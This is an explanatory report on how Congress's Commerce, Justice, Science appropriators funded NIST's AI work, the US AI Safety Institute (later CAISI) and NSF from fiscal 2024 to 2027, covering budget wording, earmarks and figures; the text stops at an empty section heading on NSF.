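# The congressional appropriators who fund NIST's AI work, the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI

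## Who decides the money, and how

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, develops measurement methods and helps write the voluntary standards that American industry uses. Since late 2023 it has also housed the federal government's office for testing advanced AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency, funds much of the nonmedical basic research at American universities. It also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. A single annual spending bill funds both agencies, along with NASA, the Justice Department and the Census Bureau. Four members of Congress at a time lead the writing of that bill: the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of each chamber's subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science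 and related agencies (CJS).

The testing office has had three names in three years, so it is easiest to call it "the center". The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change was still incomplete in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The center's official NIST page uses the third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super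 Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

According to that page, the center's staff sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and run unclassified tests of whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also assess foreign models, including for hidden security flaws, and help industry write voluntary standards. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between the center and the much older Information Technology Laboratory, so money "for AI at NIST" is not necessarily for the center.

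### The four seats

| Seat | January 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House chair | Hal Rogers (Republican, Kentucky) | Hal Rogers |
| House ranking member | Matt Cartwright (Democrat, Pennsylvania) | Grace Meng (Democrat, New York) |
| Senate chair | Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat, New Hampshire) | Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) |
| Senate ranking member | Jerry Moran | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Maryland) |

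Rogers is the only one who has kept the same seat throughout. The House Appropriations Committee's page *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* still carries his statement opening the subcommittee's first hearing of 2023. Cartwright lost reelection in 2024. Moran and Shaheen have traded the Senate chair as the majority changed. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations* lists Moran as chair in 2019 and 2020, Shaheen for the next four years, and Moran again from 2025.

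Moran has tried to legislate directly on NIST's AI work. In November 2023 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would require federal agencies to follow the AI risk management framework NIST had published that January. Van Hollen's interest in NIST is partly local. *Congress Selects New Top Appropriators for Science Agencies* (Zhang, 2025) reported that when he became ranking member, he pointed out that many of the agencies in the appropriations bill, including NIST, are based in Maryland. Meng had pushed for more NSF funding before she took the post, and in 2022 a coalition that lobbies for federally funded research gave her its award for members of Congress who support such research.

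The priorities that Rogers and Moran announced in early 2025 were in other parts of the bill. According to Zhang, Rogers named storm warnings, NASA and "rooting out waste", and Moran named space exploration and science education. A year later Rogers opened his subcommittee's vote on the fiscal 2027 bill with remarks on fraud, fentanyl, policing, weather forecasts, space and gun rights, and mentioned neither NIST nor AI. Few chairmen would mention an item as small as the center's funding in an opening statement, so the omission doesn't imply hostility. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 CJS bill at $82.6 billion, before the accounting offsets that lower the committees' own totals. The center's part of it was at most $10 million, or roughly one dollar in 8,000.

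Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Both subcommittee chairs should therefore pass back to Democrats in January 2027, most likely to Meng and Van Hollen, who already lead their party on the two subcommittees. Shaheen, the last Democrat to chair the Senate subcommittee, had more seniority and was a possible rival, but she is retiring from the Senate. These are only expectations, and after the last election the two appropriations committees took until about the start of February to finish their lists.

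Among Republicans, Rogers would drop to ranking member if his party keeps him in place. Moran is harder to predict because he is seeking the top Republican post on the full Senate committee. Its chair, Susan Collins of Maine, lost her seat in the midterms, and within a week *Murkowski vying for ranking member on Senate Appropriations Committee* (Rowe, 2026) reported that Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted to succeed her. The post would go to Murkowski by seniority, but Moran is challenging her for it, according to *Thune's leadership rattled as GOP brawl threatens to blow up Senate seniority* (Boggioni). If he wins, he might not have to leave CJS. Patty Murray of Washington leads the Democrats on both the full committee and its energy and water subcommittee, though Republicans set their own rules on holding two posts.

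### From the president's request to a signed law

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. Work on each year's bill starts with a request from the president. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office under Russell Vought, assembles the request from the agencies' submissions. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the agency's part of the fiscal 2027 request, is dated April 3, 2026. Appropriators are free to use the request as a draft or reject it, and Van Hollen boasted of having rejected the "reckless, meat ax cuts" in the request for fiscal 2026.

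Next, the full appropriations committee in each chamber splits the year's total among twelve subcommittees, following a plan drawn up by its chair, and each subcommittee must fit its bill within its share. For fiscal 2027, the House share for CJS was $77.3 billion, according to *Rogers Remarks at FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (Rogers, 2026). The Senate's bill comes to $81.1 billion. Within either total, more money for NIST means less for another agency, such as the FBI, the federal prisons or NASA. The competition gets worse toward the end of each decade, as the census approaches. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes in its opening pages that the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires, needs substantial extra money.

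The subcommittee chair then writes a bill, and the subcommittee and the full committee amend it and vote. (The Senate often goes straight to the full committee.) A log of these votes by fedbudgetguy, in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, makes it possible to follow the fiscal 2026 bill from one stage to the next:

- July 15, 2025: the House subcommittee approved its version.
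- July 17: the full Senate committee approved a different one, 19 to 10.
- September 10: the full House committee approved the House version, 34 to 28.
- January 5, 2026: negotiators published a single text that both chambers could accept, in a package with two other spending bills.
- January 8 and 15: the House passed the package 397 to 28, and the Senate 82 to 15.
- January 23: Trump signed it, almost four months into the fiscal year.

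fedbudgetguy records no floor vote in either chamber on the committees' original versions. They served as opening positions. The change in the House count, from a near-even split in committee to 397 votes on the floor, also shows at what point the ranking members count for most. In committee the majority can outvote them. In the negotiation it needs them, because most bills require 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate and neither party has had 60 seats in these years. The same arithmetic will bind the Democrats in 2027. They will hold both chairs and still need Republican votes in the Senate, and a signature from Trump.

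The leaders of the full appropriations committees also take part in the negotiation. Tom Cole of Oklahoma and Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut lead the House committee for the Republicans and Democrats, and Collins and Murray lead the Senate's. Party leaders bargain over the overall total, decide when a bill reaches the floor and choose which bills to combine. In January, Hakeem Jeffries takes over that job in the House, where he will lead a majority for the first time, as Solender (2026) noted in *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies*. In the Senate, John Thune goes from majority leader to minority leader. OMB has a second say after Congress appropriates the money, because agencies can spend it only as OMB releases it over the year.

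### What the wording decides

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a stated fiscal year. The bill itself mostly sets large sums for whole accounts. NIST's laboratories and its AI work are funded from an account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), which received $1.25 billion for fiscal 2026. Appropriators tell NIST how to divide that money in a separate document, called a committee report when it accompanies one chamber's bill and an explanatory statement when it accompanies the negotiated bill. The Senate committee has also used the second term for its own fiscal 2027 text. Instructions in the accompanying document, unlike those in the bill, are generally not law, and agencies follow them mainly because they will have to ask the same people for money the next year.

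The words before a dollar figure matter as much as the document that contains it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could have followed the instruction by spending $3 million on the center, or nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, would give a trade agency $590 million, of which "not less than" $16.4 million must go to enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports. Because that minimum is in the text of the bill, an agency head who spent less would be breaking the law if the bill is enacted.

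When no regular bill has passed by October 1, Congress can keep agencies open with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally extends the previous year's funding levels without detailed instructions. For fiscal 2027, the House committee approved its bill in May 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its text until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. A long-established laboratory can manage with a repeat of last year's funding, but this is awkward for a new office because its line in last year's budget may be tiny or may not exist.

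Members of Congress can also use earmarks to direct money to named projects in their state or district. The House officially calls these "community project funding", and the Senate calls them "congressionally directed spending". NIST receives enough earmarks to need an office for them, which NIST's *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026) introduces. Each earmark counts toward the total of the account it sits in, so NIST's headline budget can rise in a year when its own scientists get no more to spend.

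An authorization, which outsiders often confuse with an appropriation, creates a program or caps its funding but provides no money. Different committees write authorizations; for NIST, the House committee is Science, Space, and Technology. In June 2026 it voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law, rename it again, and authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Roll Call also reported a 29 to 0 vote for a companion bill that would do the same for NAIRR. Even if both bills became law with the $100 million restored, the CJS subcommittees would still decide how much money the center got. The center would gain permanence, since it now exists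 by decision of the Commerce Department, which a secretary could reverse.

### Notice before money moves

After a bill becomes law, the subcommittees still oversee how agencies spend the money through a rule on "reprogramming", which means shifting money within an account away from the plan Congress approved. The rule appears each year as section 505 of the CJS bill, and *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) sets out the current version. An agency must notify both subcommittees in writing at least 30 days before any reprogramming that creates or abolishes a program, relocates an office or its employees, or reorganizes or renames an office. It must give the same notice before adding more than $500,000 or 5 percent to a program, whichever is less, or cutting a program's money or staff by 5 percent. Planned layoffs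 also require 30 days' notice.

For a program of $10 million, the two thresholds for an increase are the same, because 5 percent of $10 million is $500,000. NIST would therefore have to write to the subcommittees before it had moved even $1 million to the center from other parts of STRS, let alone doubled its budget. The list also covers changes of name, of which the center has had two. On a plain reading, it might also cover a plan reported in October 2026 in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration meant to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier.

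The rule requires the Commerce Department only to notify Congress, however. A subcommittee chair who dislikes a letter from the department can call, complain or hold a hearing, but the department can go ahead after 30 days. It still has reason to heed objections, because the subcommittee drafts the next year's bill. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that the arrangement rests on "comity" between the branches, and that if comity fails it may put the details into law. The administration would then need a new act of Congress to change the amount for any program.

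## The first $10 million, and a year without a regular bill: fiscal 2024 and 2025

When the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, nobody had budgeted for it. The president had sent Congress his fiscal 2024 request that spring, and appropriators had drafted their bills in July. By November the fiscal year had begun, and a stopgap law was funding agencies at the previous year's level.

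Appropriators wrote their July drafts before there was an institute to fund. Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, filed the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) as the report on her bill. It gave NIST "up to the fiscal year 2023 enacted level" to expand its AI research, so NIST was supposed to do more AI work with the same money or less. By contrast, cybersecurity, forensic science and research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete foundations crack, each got "no less than" the 2023 level.

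The committee wanted NIST to develop standards and tools for testing AI systems, continue work on its risk management framework and expand its tests of facial recognition software. The passage had nothing about testing models for dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere in the report, the committee added $12 million for standards work on "critical and emerging technologies", a category that usually includes AI.

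Rogers's subcommittee approved the House version on July 14, 2023, a day after the Senate committee voted, but the full House committee never took it up. The Senate would have given NIST's laboratory account, STRS, $1,021 million and the House $1,020 million, both about 7 percent more than the year before, according to James's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2024).

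### The request for $10 million

On January 5, 2024, four senators wrote to Shaheen and Moran to ask for $10 million for the institute. Two were Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The others were Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Their letter called the institute a "cost-effective strategy" for maintaining American leadership in AI (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

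The senators also said they understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in measuring what models can do and in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST would also use it to speed up work on testing environments, form a joint research center and support a consortium that would bring the results to industry.

In February, three Democrats and three Republicans in the House, led by Haley Stevens of Michigan and Obernolte, sent a companion letter to House appropriators. According to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Representative Haley Stevens, 2024), they wanted an "additional" $10 million, on top of whatever NIST would otherwise get.

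Negotiators published the final bill on March 3, and Biden signed it on March 9, more than five months into the fiscal year. The bill provided "up to $10 million" for the institute. The four senators left out "up to" when they praised the result in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the same sum was meant to cover NIST's many duties under Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

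### Where the money came from

None of the $10 million was new money. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting head of NIST's program coordination office, described the institute's launch as a "reprogramming" of the agency's base laboratory money. Congress had just cut that base from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, the laboratories would have about $43 million less for all other work than the year before, a cut of nearly 5 percent.

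FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported how aides from both parties saw the cuts. A Democratic aide on the House Science Committee warned that other research might lose money to the institute, and said that Congress had never cut this part of NIST's budget. A Senate Republican aide said that the same part of the budget had received a large increase in 2023 and was still above its 2022 level.

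Earmarks make the cut hard to see in the headline figures. The table below lists earmarks separately, using figures from NIST's *FY 2025* and, for the last column, Szakal (2025) in *NIST Budget Update*.

| Millions of dollars | FY 2023 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 request | FY 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,157.0 |
| STRS, total | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 857.2 |
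| STRS, NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 | 857.2 |
| STRS, earmarks | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction, NIST's own facilities | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 | 87.8 |
| Construction, earmarks | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 | 0 |

In fiscal 2024, STRS grew by $127 million, but only because earmarks in the account rose by $160 million. Funding for NIST's own research fell by $33 million. According to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024), senators alone earmarked $218 million across NIST's accounts for projects such as research centers, science equipment for universities and biopharmaceutical equipment.

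The Senate committee's July 2023 list included $10 million for a materials and steel manufacturing center at Arkansas State University, the same as the AI Safety Institute's maximum. The committee directed NIST to pay the listed amounts, rather than "up to" those amounts.

### A down payment

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the institute's money a "strong down payment" and said he had fought for it, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. House Republicans' summary of the act, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*, mentions investment in AI but not the institute.

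Research and advocacy groups were less pleased. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) called the $10 million "fairly cold comfort" beside the cuts to science agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) pointed out that the money came with a cut of over 10 percent to NIST as a whole, which had hampered the agency's AI work.

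The 10 percent figure is accurate but overstates the damage to NIST's own work. Of the $167 million NIST lost, $92 million was a drop in earmarks. The agency's own programs lost about $75 million, or 6 percent, and more than half of that came from construction and repairs. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) put the drop without earmarks at 8 percent when the bill came out. The critics had a stronger case about the carve-out, because Congress had given NIST a new job and less research money in the same act.

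The Fiscal Responsibility Act, the June 2023 deal that raised the debt ceiling, held nonmilitary spending for fiscal 2024 close to the previous year's level. Appropriators still decided how to divide NIST's share, and they put $303 million of it into earmarks.

In July 2024 the institute also received money from outside the subcommittees' annual bill, through an award from the Technology Modernization Fund. This government-wide fund helps agencies pay for technology projects. Each award is for a particular project, so it could supplement the institute's budget but not replace a yearly appropriation.

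### Fiscal 2025: a larger request and no regular bill

Biden released his fiscal 2025 request two days after signing the fiscal 2024 act. The figures given for AI in the request differ because they cover different things. The Office of Management and Budget described $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department. *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, reported $76 million in new spending, $50 million of it for the institute. NIST reported a requested increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, including the institute. That increase is nearly five times the institute's first-year maximum.

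The request for NIST as a whole was only 2.6 percent above the 2024 level, but leaving out all $303 million in earmarks left room for large increases for laboratories and buildings. To follow it, appropriators would have had to give up their local projects or take the money from another agency.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that it would be "very, very tough" to go on without more money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, praised NIST's AI work but worried that new duties would distract it from its core programs. His concern applied especially to the institute, which NIST was funding out of those programs.

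That July, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024) described a 2 percent cut to the CJS bill, to $78.3 billion. The same month, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024) described an increase of $5.2 billion, to $73.7 billion. The House total is larger despite the cut because the committees started from different fiscal 2024 figures, about $79.6 billion in the House and $68.5 billion in the Senate. Neither bill became law, so the instructions in the accompanying reports never took effect.

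Instead, Trump signed a continuing resolution on March 15, 2025, that covered the rest of the fiscal year. It kept most CJS accounts at their 2024 level but removed the earmarks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). STRS fell by $223 million because Congress took the earmark money out of the account instead of giving it to the laboratories, and NIST's own research stayed at $857.2 million.

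### What the center could spend in 2025

The resolution set amounts for whole accounts and gave no new instructions for the institute. The previous year's "up to $10 million" instruction covered part of NIST's 2024 money. In May 2025, Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025) still treated it as a continuing permission, telling House appropriators that NIST could use up to $10 million a year for the institute. Even under that reading, NIST did not have to spend any of the money on the institute.

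In practice, the decision therefore moved to NIST's spending plan. According to Szakal's 2025 presentation, NIST drafts the plan, the Commerce Department and OMB review it, and Congress approves it before NIST receives the money. In June 2025, more than eight months into the fiscal year, he still listed the date of congressional approval as an estimate.

NIST planned to put $10 million of its base laboratory money into AI and $8 million into quantum technology. The AI money was for research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards. Szakal's list of these uses closely followed the one in Biden's unsuccessful $47.7 million request, but it left out the institute, which Lutnick was renaming that month. The $10 million was thus planned for AI across NIST, and the center's share could have been anything up to the full amount.

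### The National Science Foundation

NSF pays for AI research largely out of its general research budget, so the agency's total budget matters more to AI researchers than any single line item. For fiscal 2024, Biden asked for about $11.35 billion. The Senate committee proposed $9.5 billion, and the House draft proposed slightly more, $9.63 billion, even though the House's Republican majority wanted cuts. The final act provided $9.06 billion.

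That was 8 percent below NSF's 2023 total, which included a one-time supplement. Excluding the supplement, Ambrose calculated, NSF's budget rose 2.5 percent. The Senate committee had named AI among the fields it wanted NSF, NIST and the weather agency to support. The final act also raised NSF's construction budget by 25 percent, with part of the money going to start buying a supercomputer.

For fiscal 2025, NSF requested $10.2 billion. Axios reported that the request included $30 million for the second year of the NAIRR pilot and more than $2 billion for research in critical technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The continuing resolution kept NSF at $9.06 billion and included no new money for the pilot, so NSF could continue it only with existing funds.

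Even the $9.06 billion was not all available. To stay within the spending caps, Congress had labeled $2 billion of the 2024 CJS bill as emergency money, including NSF's entire $234 million construction budget. The resolution repeated the labels, and the president had to endorse them before agencies could spend the money. On March 24, 2025, OMB endorsed only $1.441 billion. James lists the eleven emergency sums in the 2024 act, and the only combination that adds up to the remaining $559 million includes all of NSF's $234 million.

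## Congress against the White House on fiscal 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by 28 percent, from $1,157 million to $832 million. According to a March 2026 briefing by Szakal, the laboratories would have lost $150 million. The rest of the cut would have eliminated the entire $175 million budget of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers.

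Congress rejected nearly all of this. It kept the manufacturing network at $175 million and cut only $13 million from the laboratories. But it left the center's maximum at $10 million, the same as in fiscal 2024.

### Two drafts and a compromise

Moran's version of the bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee approved in July 2025, would have raised NIST's funding to $1.6 billion. In its report, the committee wrote that it "provides $6,000,000" for the center. The sum was smaller than in 2024, but the wording was firmer because it omitted "up to". The committee recommended slightly more, $7 million, for research on capturing and using carbon dioxide.

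The committee's instructions were more ambitious than its funding. The committee told NIST to prioritize testing AI capabilities with the potential for "large-scale catastrophic harm", and encouraged it to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release. It also wanted regular unclassified assessments of foreign models, including Chinese ones. Two years earlier, the committee had not mentioned dangerous capabilities in its passage on AI at NIST.

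A dispute over the FBI's headquarters held up the Senate bill for a week. Van Hollen wanted to stop the administration from moving the headquarters to the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington instead of Greenbelt, Maryland. The committee broke off its meeting on July 10 over his amendment, then returned on July 17 and approved the bill without it.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill totaled $76.8 billion, according to the committee's *House Report 119-272*, compared with $79.7 billion in the Senate. The House bill included an instruction to compare Chinese and American AI capabilities. The committee's Democrats listed the bill's cuts to law enforcement first among their objections.

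Congress passed neither version by October 1. A 43-day government shutdown followed, the longest in American history, and the stopgap law that ended it ran out on January 30, 2026 (COSSA, *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills*, 2026). Negotiators published their compromise on January 5. The White House endorsed it two days later, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, although the compromise left out most of the cuts the president had requested. Both chambers then passed it by wide margins.

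### What the act gave the center

The negotiators' instructions on AI, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, require NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

NIST could follow both instructions by spending all $55 million in its older laboratories. The center could receive more than the Senate had proposed, but the wording was less firm than the Senate's. Negotiators kept the instructions on testing. They explicitly endorsed the passages on foreign models and on comparing Chinese and American systems, and left other committee instructions in force unless the final text contradicted them.

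The same negotiators set a minimum for policing sales of advanced AI chips. They gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, an increase of "not less than" $10 million over its 2024 level for this work.

Appropriators also tried to tighten their control over how agencies carried out the act. The Senate Appropriations Committee had complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for fiscal 2025, and it had limited their ability to transfer money. In the final explanatory statement, negotiators asked for plans within 45 days of enactment. They also wrote that agencies could not cut or reprogram any program named in the statement without the committees' approval, which goes beyond the 30 days' notice in section 505.

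Section 4 of the act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives this statement the same standing as one from a formal House-Senate conference, but the statement is still not law. The 45 days ran out on March 9. Szakal listed NIST's plan as under review within the executive branch in his March 27 briefing.

### $663 million in earmarks

NIST's total appropriation rose by $690 million in fiscal 2026, to a little under $1.85 billion. Earmarks account for $663 million of the increase. The table combines figures from the final explanatory statement, Szakal, and the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027.

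| Millions of dollars | FY 2025 | FY 2026 request | FY 2026 act | FY 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 1,299.8 |
| STRS, total | 857.2 | 707.2 | 1,249.2 | 1,000.0 |
| STRS, earmarks | 0 | 0 | 405.3 | 274.6 |
| STRS, NIST's own research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 725.4 |
| Construction, total | 87.8 | 87.8 | 385.9 | 87.8 |
| Construction, earmarks | 0 | 0 | 257.9 | 0 |
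| Construction, NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 |

STRS grew by $392 million, but $405 million of the account was earmarked for other institutions' projects. That left NIST $843.9 million for its own research, $13.3 million less than the year before and 5 percent less than in 2023. Two-thirds of the construction account also went to other institutions' buildings, although NIST got $40 million more to repair its own. Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget rose by about 2 percent.

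In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, Democrats credited the act with $1.25 billion "to spur research advances" in fields such as AI and quantum science. That figure is the whole STRS account, including earmarks. The Democrats were right that Congress had blocked a $150 million cut to the laboratories, but their summary omitted the small cut the laboratories still took.

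Szakal told NIST's advisers that the agency would protect work on critical and emerging technologies, cybersecurity, communications networks and measurement services, and spread the cut over everything else. That probably made AI funding safer than funding for most of the agency's other work.

The table of earmarks at the end of the final statement names each project's sponsors, and three of the four CJS leaders' home states appear in the part that lists House members' STRS projects:

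- **New York.** Meng sponsored three projects at Queens College, worth $3.1 million together: a technology and innovation hub, a nanofabrication facility and a digital forensics group.
- **Kansas.** Moran and Representative Sharice Davids, a Kansas Democrat, sponsored $5 million for research on advanced manufacturing and supply chains at Kansas State University's Olathe campus.
- **Maryland.** Representative Glenn Ivey, a Democrat, sponsored $1 million for an AI center at the University of Maryland.

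Rogers's name is not on any of these projects. Capitol Releases carries a separate list of projects in the CJS bill from Angela Alsobrooks, Van Hollen's fellow Maryland senator. It includes $151,000 for weather stations and air quality sensors at Goucher College.

At least a dozen of the House members' projects have AI in their titles, and together they received about $17 million. They include a "trustworthy AI" consortium in western Michigan, a center for generative AI at Virginia State University and a project on AI in steelmaking at Arkansas State University. Congress therefore directed more NIST money to local AI projects, which the agency had to fund in full, than it allowed NIST to spend on its own testing center.

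Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, counted the CJS bill's $1.7 billion in earmarks among the deal's achievements, along with money for science that reaches every state. The rules limit earmarks to nonprofit recipients, require a clear link to the agency's mission, and make members disclose who gets the money. Another argument for earmarks is that a member with a project in the bill has a reason to vote for it, and NIST's laboratories depend on the same votes.

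However, the link between the earmarks and NIST's mission is often hard to see. The 2026 list includes equipment for a paralysis research center in Miami and a biological station at a former landfill on Staten Island. In the fiscal 2027 table, the House Appropriations Committee included $740,000 for cancer research equipment at Augusta University in Georgia. These projects may all be worthwhile, but NIST's scientists did not choose them, and NIST has to oversee them as it would any other outside grant. Two percent of the earmarked money would have prevented the 2026 cut to NIST's own research, and 1.5 percent would have doubled CAISI's maximum funding.

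That comparison assumes appropriators would otherwise have given the money to NIST, but they might not have. When Congress removed the earmarks in fiscal 2025, the laboratories received none of the savings. The stronger complaint is that earmarks make NIST's budget appear to have grown by 60 percent, so the agency will find it hard to argue that it is short of money.

### Fiscal 2027: more for the center, less for the laboratories

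The administration proposed cuts again for fiscal 2027. Comparisons published by Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee imply a request of about $729 million for NIST's own research, $115 million less than Congress had just provided. The request again included no money for the manufacturing network.

Twenty-six universities, companies and advocacy groups wrote to Rogers, Meng, Cole and DeLauro on April 21, 2026, to ask for more money for NIST and the center. They did not name a sum in the letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They described the center as having $10 million "allocated" to it, again omitting the words "up to" before the figure.

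The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28. The bill raised the center's ceiling to $15 million, the first increase above the 2024 level that either chamber's committee had proposed in a published bill since that year's act. It also required NIST to use part of the $15 million for a new grant program on the security of AI chips and "secure location verification", meaning ways to confirm where a chip is. These could help the government find chips that smugglers have taken to countries under export controls.

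The committee did not say how much of the money should go to grants. If the grants cost $5 million, the center would have the same maximum for everything else as it had in 2024, and less if they cost more.

The House report would also give NIST several new tasks. NIST would have 180 days to write a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use, including checks on suppliers, data and models, and to publish guidance on the security of open-source models. The committee also wanted help for small businesses that use AI, and standards for AI agents. It left out the $55 million minimum for AI across NIST but kept a guarantee that quantum research would receive at least its 2026 funding.

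The cut to the laboratories is much larger than the center's possible gain. Subtracting $274.6 million in earmarks from the House's $1 billion for STRS leaves $725.4 million for NIST's own research, a cut of 14 percent. The House committee restored the manufacturing network and funded its members' projects, but left the laboratories about $4 million less than the White House had requested. Senators can add their own earmarks in the negotiation, which would reduce the laboratories' share further unless the final bill raises the total for STRS.

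House appropriators found money for AI policy elsewhere in the Commerce Department. They nearly doubled the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, adding $215 million to reach the $450 million the administration had requested. The bureau does much more than control AI chips, but the increase is 14 times the center's proposed ceiling. The tight overall limit did not prevent large increases where the committee's leaders and the White House agreed.

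In their summary, Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee criticized the cuts to research, accusing Republicans of "attacks on America's scientific and economic competitiveness" and citing the $119 million cut to NIST. They did not discuss the center. Their other objections included cuts to economic development grants, to legal aid and to gun-trafficking investigations, which they expected to lose hundreds of jobs.

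### The Senate draft and the authorization bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its CJS bill on November 12, along with four other spending bills. The committee marked the CJS text as a draft for use before a committee vote, so it has less standing than the House committee's bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and gives no figure for the center. It doesn't specify whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks. Without earmarks, NIST received $1.18 billion in fiscal 2026 and would receive $1.03 billion under the House bill. If the Senate figure also excludes earmarks, it falls about halfway between those two amounts. If it includes them, the Senate would be proposing a lower total than the House and a very deep cut from the 2026 total.

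The House Science Committee had been more generous to the center in June, when it approved Obernolte's bill to authorize $20 million a year, but unlike the appropriators, it did not have to fit the money within a fixed total. Besides the withdrawn amendment for $100 million, another amendment concerned a cap on expert hires, which more funding alone would not remove.

### The National Science Foundation

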